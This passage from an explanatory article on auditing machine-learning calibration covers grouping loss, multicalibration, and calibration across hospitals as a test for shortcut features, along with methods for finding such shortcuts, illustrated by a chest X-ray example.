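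A text experiment had a similar result. The language model BART, fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers, had detectable grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in fine-tuning, but not on new questions about the original five.

A plausible reason is that training pushes scores towards the posterior probability only for data like the training data. On other data, features that the network could safely ignore in training may start to matter. But a result of "no detectable grouping loss" doesn't rule out grouping loss, because the method gives no upper bound on it. A tree can miss a group whose boundary is complicated, or one that isn't represented in the penultimate layer.

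### Hidden groups in language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to language models that answer factual questions. They drew both the questions and the correct answers from a knowledge base, with about 10,000 questions each on people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs.

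In one test, researchers asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed its confidence from the agreement among repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. Calibration was better for well-known people than for obscure ones, with fame measured by the number of Wikipedia links to each person. Nationality made a larger difference. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for Indian and Chinese people.

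Chen and colleagues then fitted a decision tree with eight regions to the model's internal representation of each question and ran a separate isotonic regression in each region. The gain over ordinary isotonic regression was largest for questions about composers when Mistral-7B wrote down its confidence. Ordinary isotonic regression cut the Brier score from 1.28 to 0.34 (on the two-label scale, where the worst value is 2) but barely changed the estimated grouping loss, which went from 0.096 to 0.091. Correcting each region separately reduced the Brier score to 0.27 and the estimated grouping loss to 0.009. The extra gain was small in many of the other comparisons, and there was none on two sets of open-ended questions.

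These are early results on small models. Later work covers other groups and newer models. For example, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares calibration across more than 100 languages in eight model families and reports systematic gaps between English and the other languages.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, replace the tree with a learned map of the inputs. They estimate the average residual at each input x, δ(x) = E[Y − S | X = x], by averaging the residuals of cases near x on the map, giving the nearest cases the most weight. The average residual is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. The smooth ECE from the previous section also averages residuals, but over cases with similar scores.

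They train the map to make the squares of these local averages as large as possible. If the map mixes scans from hospitals A and B, residuals of +0.15 and −0.15 cancel and the average square is zero. If it separates them, the average square is 0.0225, the same as the grouping loss. A penalty on points with too few neighbours keeps the training from inflating the average square by placing every scan far from all the others. Each local average would then be a single patient's residual, and the average square would be 0.16, mostly from chance.

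The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local errors on artificial data with three hidden clusters, whose errors cancelled in the overall reliability diagram. The researchers then tested 12 base language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worse of the two discovered regions, one overconfident and one underconfident, had a smooth ECE at least 0.06 above the overall figure. These regions held 41% of the test cases on average.

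The other 30 combinations had smaller gaps, and some models were overconfident by about the same amount everywhere. In several model families, the variation grew with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some subjects than in others, but they did not test this explanation.

They also used the local averages to correct the scores. This reduced the error in the discovered regions without harming cases that were already well calibrated. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the score, improved overall calibration but often made those cases worse.

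### Multicalibration

Searching for hidden groups doesn't settle which groups a network's scores should be calibrated for. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a standard called multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Someone specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the scores must be approximately calibrated within each one. For example, in every group, about 80% of the members given a score of 0.80 should turn out positive.

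They were concerned about fairness. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but its creditworthy members would be refused loans. The bank's scores fail the standard if the collection also includes a group made up of those members, identified by their records. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) describes a medical case in which calibration errors differed by race in a system that selected high-risk patients for extra care. When the threshold for selection is fixed, such errors can give some groups less access to care than others.

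Calibration for every possible group would require perfect predictions, which no finite sample can support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four attributes, can identify from the data. A richer set of rules gives a stronger guarantee.

One way to reach the standard is to repeatedly find the worst error and correct it, as Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. For each combination of a group and a score, the procedure squares the gap between the score and the actual outcome rate, then multiplies the result by the combination's share of all cases. It replaces the score with the outcome rate in the combination where this product is largest. It then rechecks every group and repeats the correction until no group's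 error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the collection for the X-ray network has three groups: patients at hospital A, patients at hospital B, and patients over 65. At A, 95% of patients are ill, whatever their age. At B, 225 of the 300 older patients and 100 of the 200 younger ones are ill.

| Correction | Patients | Old score | New score | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | – | 0.80 | 0.1600 |
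| Hospital A | 500 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.1488 |
| Hospital B | 500 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.1375 |
| Over 65, scored 0.65 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.1345 |
| Hospital B, scored 0.65 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.1300 |

The third correction shows why the loop must recheck groups it has already corrected. Raising the older patients to 0.75 leaves only hospital B's younger patients at 0.65, and half of them are ill, so hospital B needs a second correction. Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the quantity the procedure used to choose it (0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125 for hospital A), so the loop cannot run forever.

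The same property means that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. In practice, corrections fitted to a finite sample can still make predictions worse.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, add that companies had rarely used multicalibration partly because users had to define every group by hand and the methods were slow with many groups. Their method, *MCGRAD* (2025), needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It fits a series of small decision trees to the features and the current score, so the trees can pick out combinations such as "over 65 and scored near 0.65". Each round of corrections changes the scores, so the method repeats the fitting with the new ones until the log-loss on held-out cases stops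 falling. If the first round makes that loss worse, it keeps the original scores.

Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 public datasets, using logistic regression to produce the initial scores. To measure the error in a group, they sorted its members by score, found the range of scores with the largest total residual, and divided that total by the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Their multicalibration error is the largest result across all groups.

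MCGrad lowered this error by 56.1% on average for a very large set of groups, none of them specified in advance, and did best on 10 of the 11 datasets. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues lowered it by 1.4% on average but raised it on four datasets. The results were closer for small sets of groups chosen beforehand, which only the competing methods were given directly. For these groups, MCGrad lowered the error by 54% on average, compared with 51% for the best competing method and 36% for the original algorithm. On six datasets, the error was more than twice as high when MCGrad stopped after one round.

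At Meta, 24 of 27 models in live comparisons did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses only the score. Among 120 other production models, MCGrad improved the ECE in 86% and the log-loss in 88.7%, but the ECE rose by at least 7.56% in a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the worst cases and attributed most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. These are Meta's own results, but the number of models makes them the best evidence so far that multicalibration is practical on a large scale.

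Fedorova and colleagues applied the find-and-correct loop to answers from the language model Qwen3-8B. They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A second language model labelled these features, such as whether the chain of thought expressed uncertainty or considered several answers.

Answers about computer security with a score between 0.7 and 0.8 looked well calibrated after a correction by topic alone, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% where the chain of thought had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% elsewhere. The percentages imply that these groups contained only 34 and 53 answers. The 40-point difference is still more than four standard errors, although the researchers may have picked the example because it was striking. Correcting by such groups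 as well as by topic lowered the Brier score on held-out answers by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with correcting by topic alone.

The groups are useful as long as they correlate with errors in the scores, even if the chain of thought does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same approach to judges, language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A judge may favour the answer that comes first, the longer answer, or the one from its own model family. The paper treats each of these known biases as a group in which the judge's confidence is systematically off. Its method corrects the scores using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so nobody has to name the groups.

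The paper proves a limit on the error that can remain after correction. Part of that limit is the share of the judge's error that the embeddings fail to capture, multiplied by the share of the group's membership that they fail to capture. The product is small if either share is small, so a correction can protect a group that the embeddings do not identify, as long as they capture the pattern of errors. If they capture neither, a bias can survive even when the scores pass every check based on the embeddings. Including group membership as a direct input removes this part of the error, so auditors should supply any group they already suspect is affected rather than rely on the search to find it.

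### How a search manufactures groups

If an auditor checks enough groups, some will look badly miscalibrated even when the network is perfect. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients really has an 80% chance of pneumonia, and the auditor checks 200 groups of 100 patients, defined by age, sex, machine, time of day and combinations of these. The share of ill patients in a group has a standard error of 4 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten groups will look miscalibrated by chance. The worst will typically be about 12 points off, nearly as far as the real gap of 15 points at each hospital.

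If a group did better than its scores predicted, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap either to neglect, meaning the learning algorithm overlooked something, or to luck. They illustrate luck with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, eight of which turn out wet. The forecast was too pessimistic for the two sunny days, but nothing beforehand distinguished them from the others. A group counts as neglected only if a rule could have identified it without knowing the outcomes.

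Using separate data for discovery and testing guards against mistaking chance for a real error. The auditor searches the discovery set freely, writes down the rule that defines each suspicious group and the direction of its error, and then applies the rule once to the test set. A group whose 12-point gap was due to luck will have an expected gap of zero there. A group with a real error will still show a gap, though usually a smaller one, because the search tends to pick groups whose errors chance has exaggerated. The auditor should therefore report the gap from the test set.

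If an auditor tests five groups on the test set, she can require significance at the 1% level for each, which keeps the chance of any false finding below about 5%. All scans of one patient should go into the same set, or some of the patients used to find the groups will also be used to test them.

An even split leaves about 250 scans from each hospital in the test set. The standard errors are about 1.4 points at A and 3.0 points at B, so gaps of 15 points are easy to detect. In a group of 50 scans, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so a real gap of 5 points would probably go undetected.

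A correction loop needs more care than a single search because each step chooses a group based on the results of previous steps, so errors that fit the sample by chance can build up. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one case can influence the result. The simplest bound on the number of examples their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of one over the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups therefore raises the bound only slightly, while allowing much smaller ones raises it sharply.

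The split sample used by Perez-Lebel and colleagues and MCGrad's stopping rule are safeguards of the same kind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran their whole procedure on shuffled labels, where any regions it found would be spurious.

### Missing information or a shortcut

If the test set confirms that the scores are too low in one region of scans and too high in another, the network might be ignoring something useful, such as fluid around the lungs, or using a shortcut, such as the text label on scans from portable machines. If nearly every scan at B has the label and none at A does, the label could raise B's scores from 0.65 to 0.80, and its absence could lower A's from 0.95 to 0.80. The reliability diagram, the hidden regions and the grouping loss would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the network should be trained to use the fluid or to ignore the label.

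The rule that defines a region doesn't show why the model is miscalibrated there either. A tree may split the scans by a feature that is only correlated with the cause, since the hospital, the machine and the patient's age are often related. The hospitals may also record pneumonia differently, in which case the miscalibration comes partly from the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their method locates miscalibrated regions but doesn't explain them.

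A low grouping loss also doesn't rule out a shortcut. The first two corrections in the loop above removed the grouping loss between the hospitals by making each score depend on the hospital. If hospital B starts to admit sicker patients, its score of 0.65 will be too low, even if it matched the outcomes in the audit well.

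## Comparing calibration across sources of data

Among patients with a score of 0.80, 95% were ill at hospital A and 65% at hospital B. An auditor can correct each hospital's scores separately, but the difference may be evidence of a shortcut. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind the score relate to illness differently at the two hospitals, so the relationship may be unstable. If 90% are ill at both, the classifier may be robust.

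### Calibration in every environment

An environment is a source of data, such as one hospital or one website, within which conditions are roughly alike. By the definition of Wald and colleagues, a summary of the input, Φ(X), contains a spurious correlation if the label Y still depends on the environment E among cases with the same summary. The network's score S is one such summary. For a yes-or-no label, the score is free of spurious correlations when

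P(Y = 1 | S = s, E = e)

is the same in every environment where the score s occurs. The paper's term for a classifier with this property is "invariant".

A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, because the outcome rate at each score equals the score everywhere. Conversely, the paper's first lemma shows that if a classifier is invariant, a single relabelling of its scores makes it calibrated in every environment without raising its squared error in any of them. For example, if 70% of patients with a score of 0.80 are ill at both hospitals, replacing 0.80 with 0.70 corrects the scores at both. If the rates are 95% at one hospital and 65% at the other, no single replacement corrects both. An auditor should therefore recalibrate the scores on the pooled data first and then look for differences that remain between environments.

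As with ordinary calibration, a classifier can meet this standard without being useful. For example, if all the hospitals have the same average illness rate, it can give every patient that rate. A network can also pass because its scores at different hospitals do not overlap. Once an auditor has corrected the X-ray scores to 0.95 at A and 0.65 at B, the network meets the definition of invariance even though its scores depend only on the hospital. The comparison is informative only for scores that many patients receive in each environment.

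### When calibration rules out a spurious feature

Wald and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of data, a classifier that is calibrated in enough environments cannot use spurious features. In their model, the illness produces the features, and each feature follows a bell curve whose average depends on whether the patient is ill. The curves for stable features, such as signs of infection in the lungs, are the same in every environment, while those for spurious features, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays, vary. The classifier is linear, meaning that it converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability.

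The theorem has three main conditions:

- There are more than twice as many environments as spurious features.
- The environments are in general position, which means roughly that their averages and variances do not line up by coincidence.
- The environment has no direct effect on the label. In this model, the share of ill patients is the same everywhere.

Under these conditions, a linear classifier that is calibrated in every training environment gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then also calibrated in any new environment of the same kind.

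An example with one stable feature and one spurious feature shows why. Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill. Lung cloudiness averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a variance of 1. A marker on the scan averages +m in ill patients and −m in healthy ones, with a variance of v, where m and v depend on the hospital. The two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The classifier multiplies the cloudiness by a and the marker by w, and treats the sum as the log-odds of illness.

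Among ill patients, the sum has an average of M = a + wm and a variance of V = a² + w²v. Among healthy patients, the average is −M and the variance is the same. By the formula for the bell curve, the true log-odds of illness for a patient whose sum is z are 2Mz/V. The classifier is calibrated if this equals z, which requires 2M = V, or

2(a + wm) = a² + w²v.

If w is zero, m and v disappear from the equation, and a = 2 gives a classifier that is calibrated at every hospital. If w is not zero, each hospital adds an equation that the same a and w have to satisfy. Two hospitals' equations can still have a shared solution by coincidence. With a = 2 and w = 1, the classifier is calibrated where m = 0.5 and v = 1, and also where m = 1 and v = 2, because the correct weight for the marker is the same at both. The classifier will be miscalibrated at a third hospital unless that hospital's point (m,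 v) lies on the line through the other two. More spurious features mean more weights to rule out, so the proof needs more environments.

These conditions are hard to meet in an audit of real scans. Nobody knows how many spurious features a scan contains, and few auditors have data from more than a handful of hospitals. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Wald and colleagues present it as motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

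A more basic difficulty is that the theorem cannot extend to flexible networks, such as deep networks, without a further condition, for example that the scan does not reveal the hospital. If a network can recognise the hospital from the scan, it can output the true probability of illness at that hospital given the scan. It is then calibrated at every training hospital, but it still uses each marker as far as the marker is predictive there. This is a realistic possibility, since Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital almost perfectly. A linear classifier cannot adjust to each hospital in this way because it applies the same weights everywhere.

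Later theory has not removed this difficulty. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) still work with linear relationships and normal distributions, and leave extending their hardness results to other models for future work. They study how to recover the stable features, not calibration. They mainly show that recovering these features can be computationally infeasible even with enough data, though this result depends on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem.

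### Experiments with calibration across environments

Wald and colleagues first tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In one version, the digit's shape matches the recorded label in 75% of images. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

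A classifier that uses colour would be calibrated on the pooled training data with a confidence of 0.85, but its accuracy would be 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses shape could give a confidence of 0.75 and be right 75% of the time in all three environments.

The researchers trained 300 networks, 100 with each of three methods. When they chose the network with the best accuracy in the training environments, it scored 85.4% there and 11.0% in the test environment. They then chose the network with the lowest average ECE across the two training environments from those that met a minimum training accuracy. This network scored 65.0% in the test environment when the minimum was below 75%, but test accuracy dropped sharply when the minimum was above 75%. An auditor who didn't know how accurate a network using only shape could be would have trouble choosing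 the minimum.

Average ECE in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy. The correlation was −0.59 for the penalty used by IRMv1, an earlier method that trains networks to find stable features.

The researchers also used real data from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the training and test data differ. They compared three ways to improve calibration. The pooled correction applies isotonic regression to all environments together. The worst-case correction also fits a rising function to the scores, but chooses the one that minimises the squared error in the environment where it is largest. The third method, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for calibration error in each environment.

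| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Pooled correction | Worst-case correction | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: accuracy on tumour images from a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| FMoW: accuracy on satellite images from the worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| CivilComments: average accuracy across groups in detecting toxic comments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

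Correcting the scores can change accuracy because it moves some of them across the decision threshold. On Camelyon17, the worst-case correction was no better than the pooled one, and on CivilComments most of the gain came from the pooled correction, which does not use the environments. The FMoW results are better evidence for the value of comparing environments. CLOvE did best on all three datasets, but it trained on validation data that the original network had not learned from, so the extra examples may explain part of its gain. On Camelyon17, the accuracy of the standard networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over only four runs.

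Methods that train for invariance can learn some stable features less effectively than others, as *DivIL* (2025) reports for IRMv1 and a similar method, VREx, on synthetic data.

### Different illness rates without a shortcut

Hospitals rarely have the same share of ill patients, as the theorem requires. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a difference:

odds of illness at a given score = strength of the evidence × odds of illness at the hospital.

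A score's likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence it provides. It is the rate at which ill patients get that score divided by the rate at which healthy patients do. If the disease looks the same on scans everywhere, a given score has the same likelihood ratio everywhere.

Outcome rates at the same score can differ greatly between sources of data even when the network uses no shortcut. For example, if a network looks only at the lungs and was trained where half the patients were ill, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of about 0.31 in a clinic where 10% are ill. The likelihood ratio is 4 in both places, but the prior odds of illness fall from 1 to 1/9.

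When illness rates differ in this way, no imperfect network can be calibrated at both hospitals. If the odds of illness are twice as high at one hospital, they are also twice as high there among patients with the same score, so the score can match the probability of illness at both hospitals only where it is 0 or 1. An auditor who doesn't adjust for illness rates will therefore find a spurious correlation in every imperfect network, whether or not it has one.

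In the X-ray example, the odds of illness at a score of 0.80 are 19 at hospital A and about 1.86 at hospital B, a ratio of 10.2. Illness rates alone could explain this only if the odds of illness among all scans also differed about tenfold, as they would if 76% of patients were ill at A and 24% at B. Real hospitals can differ even more than this, as the odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH differ 43-fold.

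Suppose instead that 40% of all patients are ill at A and 20% at B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of illness among all patients | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Odds of illness at a score of 0.80 | 19 | 1.86 | 10.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 28.5 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

The difference in illness rates accounts for a factor of 2.7 in the odds, leaving a factor of 3.8 unexplained. If it accounted for the whole gap, the 95% rate at A would correspond to 88% at B, but the observed rate at B was 65%. With 500 scans from each hospital at this score, and treating the overall illness rates as known, the 95% interval for the remaining factor runs from about 2.5 to 6.0, so the score means something different at the two hospitals even after the adjustment. With only 50 scans from each, the interval would run from just below 1 to about 15, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

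This adjustment is right only if ill patients at one hospital resemble ill patients at the other, and the same is true of healthy patients. Suppose A has more illness because more of its patients smoke, and the network receives each patient's smoking history. The network's score should already reflect the extra risk, so adjusting for the illness rate would create an error. Wald and colleagues allow illness rates to differ for such reasons in a second theorem, which covers numerical outcomes. The auditor therefore has to find out why the rates differ before adjusting for them.

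Comparing several scores helps to test whether only the illness rate differs between A and B. If so, the ratio between the odds at A and B should be the same at every score. A ratio of 10 at a score of 0.80 and 2 at a score of 0.30 would suggest another cause. However, a constant ratio doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the ratio would also be constant if a text label on every scan at B added the same amount to each logit.

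### Multicalibration beyond changes in the input

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration as calibration within groups defined by the input. These groups can represent a hospital with older patients or different machines, but not one where the same scan corresponds to a different probability of illness. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to groups that also depend on the outcome.

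Their groups are weights, h(x, y), on combinations of a scan and an outcome. For hospital A, the weight is the frequency of that combination at A divided by its frequency in the pooled data. The requirement is that, at every score, the weighted residuals average to zero:

E[h(X, Y)(Y − S) | S] = 0.

Weighting the pooled cases this way gives them the same distribution as A's patients, so the requirement amounts to calibration at A. Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration with one such weight for each environment is equivalent to invariance. Unlike the theorem about spurious features, this result holds for any predictor, but it does not show which features the predictor uses.

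The result also covers approximate calibration. If the average squared value of the left-hand side is at most α for every weight, then no relabelling of the scores can lower the squared error in any environment by more than 2√α. This limit is loose. In the X-ray example, if the scans reveal the hospital, α is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the limit is 0.30, but the best relabelling at either hospital lowers the squared error by only 0.0225.

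An auditor can also write down a weight that describes how a future hospital might differ from those in the data, and require calibration under it. But each extra weight rules out more predictors. When groups depend only on the input, the posterior probability always satisfies the requirement. If h(x, y) = y is among the weights, only a perfect predictor of the outcome can satisfy it. A change in the illness rate alone leads to this impossible requirement, because its weight depends only on the outcome.

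To train such a predictor, Wu and colleagues sort cases by their current predictions and use the weights to fit the outcomes within each level. They then retrain the model to predict these fitted values from the input alone, and repeat the process. In predicting personal income, with occupations as environments, the method had a typical error of 0.428, compared with 0.487 for standard training and 0.455 for CLOvE. A model trained on data from the test population reached 0.332, which means much of the loss from the shift remained. In predicting poverty in Africa from satellite images, the method's correlation with the true values was 0.50 in the worse of urban and rural areas, compared with 0.48 for standard training. That difference is well within the uncertainty. All the experiments involved numerical predictions, so they don't show how well the method works for classifiers.

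### Running the comparison

An auditor who suspects that a feature is a shortcut should choose environments in which its link to the outcome varies. If the text label from portable machines goes with pneumonia equally often at every hospital, the scores can match the outcomes everywhere even though the network relies on the label. Zhou and colleagues prove for their linear model that no amount of data can separate a spurious feature from the stable ones if its link to the outcome is the same in every environment. In their artificial tests, increasing the difference between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 on their scale raised the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Data from a few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

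To check for this variation, the auditor can calculate the correlation between the feature and the label in each environment and subtract the lowest from the highest. For the text label, a good set of environments would include hospitals A and B, which use portable machines for different kinds of patient, and a third hospital whose portable machines don't print one. At least one hospital should be absent from the training data, so that the network cannot have learned its illness rate.

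The auditor then recalibrates the scores on a pooled sample and uses patients outside that sample to draw a reliability curve for each hospital. All the curves should use the same bins and have bootstrap intervals. The auditor compares them only at scores that occur often at every hospital, and adjusts for differences in illness rates where the reason for those differences justifies it. If the hospitals record pneumonia differently, a panel of doctors should label a sample from each hospital by the same criteria.

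If a gap remains, the evidence behind the score is unstable across these hospitals. The cause may be a shortcut, or ill patients at hospital A may have more advanced disease. Covering the text label on the scans would directly test whether the model uses that label as a shortcut.

If no gap remains, the auditor should state which features varied and which did not. For example, comparing three hospitals that use the same brand of scanner does not test whether the network stays calibrated on another brand. Wald and colleagues note that a network calibrated in several environments is also calibrated on any mixture of them. A network calibrated at hospitals A and B is calibrated for a group with 90% of its patients from A and 10% from B, provided the patients from each hospital resemble that hospital's usual patients. Concluding that the network is calibrated at a new hospital requires further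 assumptions or a new test.

### Calibration under new conditions

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues examined calibration under dataset shift, a difference between the training data and later data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for years afterwards, most studies of new calibration methods still used test data from the same source as the training data. Those that did study shift mostly used artificially corrupted images.

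Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts in the data, including new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue slides and photographs from other places. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on familiar and shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several networks also improved calibration. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simpler corrections.

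For a single network, the most effective strategy was to add a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the held-out data used to fit the correction. This worked with every type of correction tested. For groups of networks, it was better to leave out the unrelated images and correct each network before averaging.

One of the eight tasks was to tell healthy chest X-rays from diseased ones in two American collections, which differed in their scanners, illness rates and patients. A test like this measures how reliable the scores are in a new place, but a calibration error could come from any of these three differences, so the error alone would not be evidence of a shortcut.

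Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on data like the training data. A correction that helps at a new hospital may therefore worsen calibration at A and B, so the auditor should measure its effect at all three before recommending it.

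## Identifying the feature and testing whether the network uses it

After the adjustment for illness rates, a score of 0.80 still went with more illness at hospital A than at hospital B, so the score depends on something whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals. To identify it, the auditor first lists candidate features, then changes each one in turn to see whether the network's score changes. She needs the second step because most ways of finding a candidate don't show that the network relies on it.

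### Searching for suspects

The cheapest search uses only the data. The auditor counts how often each feature occurs with each label and looks for features that are both common and unevenly spread. For text, a standard measure is local mutual information. For a word w and a label y, it is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

where p(w, y) is the share of all words in the data that are w and come from a text labelled y. Suppose a collection of reviews has 100,000 words, half of them in positive reviews. "Awesome" occurs 200 times, 190 of them in positive reviews, which gives an LMI of 0.0012. "The" occurs 5,000 times, 2,550 of them in positive reviews, and gets 0.0005. A director's name that occurs three times, always in positive reviews, gets only 0.00002, because the first factor keeps rare coincidences away from the top of the list.

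This method finds only features that somebody has thought to count. An auditor can count diagnoses by scanner or printed marker, but not by a faint difference in contrast that nobody has recorded. The counts also don't distinguish accidental cues from legitimate ones like "awesome", and a network may not use a feature even if the association is strong.

Attribution methods start from the network instead. They take one prediction and divide its score among the parts of the input, usually as a heat map. Integrated gradients does this by fading the input in from a blank baseline, such as a black image, and measuring how strongly the output responds to each part along the way:

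attribution of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to part i on the way from b to x,

where x is the input and b the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and b.

A feature's attribution can differ from the amount the network's output would fall if the feature were removed. Suppose portable machines leave both a printed marker and a bright border, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of the two strengths, capped at 1. On a scan with both at full strength, integrated gradients gives each an attribution of 0.5. But removing the marker would leave the output at 1, because the border alone is enough. Attributions also depend on the baseline. A black bar across a scan gets no attribution when the baseline is a black image, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero at those pixels.

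A heat map also describes only one image, and the cue may be missing from the images the auditor looks at. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, computes a heat map for every image and clusters similar maps. Each cluster should correspond to one way the network reaches a decision. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy on a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The method assumes that images with the same cue have similar maps and that a person can tell from a cluster what the cue is.

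Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, leave more of that interpretation to language models. They silence different 100-millisecond pieces of a sound clip to find which most affect the classifier's output, and keep the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains of each clip. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring concepts and keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree. For a classifier of applause trained on clips that also contained laughter, the models agreed most on the concept "laughter".

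The auditor can also search the network's internal activations. To build a concept activation vector, the auditor collects images with and without a suspected feature and finds the direction in which their activations differ. The slope of the network's output along that direction measures the network's sensitivity to the feature. All the images should come from one class. Otherwise, if most scans with a marker are of ill patients, the direction will reflect the illness as well as the marker.

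Unlike a concept vector, a sparse autoencoder does not require the auditor to name a suspected shortcut first. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. The auditor looks at the images that activate each feature most and tries to name what they share. This works if the shortcut corresponds to one or a few features, but a cue that the autoencoder spreads over many features, or fails to reconstruct, will not appear on the list.

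### How reliable the searches are

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on artefacts planted in images. They then tested attribution maps, concept activations and rankings of the most influential training examples. These explanations were ineffective at revealing the artefact to someone who did not know what to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact it did not use.

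Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had similar trouble with SpRAy even though they already knew which feature was misleading. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and a misleading feature that accompanied the label in 98% of cases in at least one class. Sorting the images by that feature with SpRAy worked almost perfectly for artificial pictures in which the feature was background brightness. For photographs of faces with a watermark of varying strength, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have held 10, and only six of the 30 belonged there. When the feature was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

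Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so after trying many settings, the researchers drew most clusters by hand on plots of the data. They doubt that someone who did not know the feature could have done the same. SpRAy also found features they had not planned. In tissue images from two hospitals, it grouped some images by a black bar covering part of the picture, not by the hospitals' different stains. The bar happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. It distracted from the feature the researchers were looking for, but finding it would have been useful in a real audit.

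An auditor should therefore use several searches and treat a failure to find suspicious features as weak evidence that the network uses no shortcuts. Doctors and technicians can suggest other features, since they know how the hospital makes its scans.

### Features that a network encodes but does not use

A common way to check for a suspected feature is to train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict it from the network's activations. If the probe can identify which scans have a marker, the network has encoded the marker, but it may not use it. Suppose the network's last internal layer has two activations, one for cloudiness of the lungs and one for the marker, and the network computes the score from 2 × cloudiness + 0 × marker. The probe will detect the marker perfectly, but adding or removing the marker will not change the score.

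*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a network trained to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. The first version's training data included 4,975 women with the condition and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without it and 25 men with it. The second version's data had equal numbers in all four groups. The first version did far worse on women without the condition and men with it.

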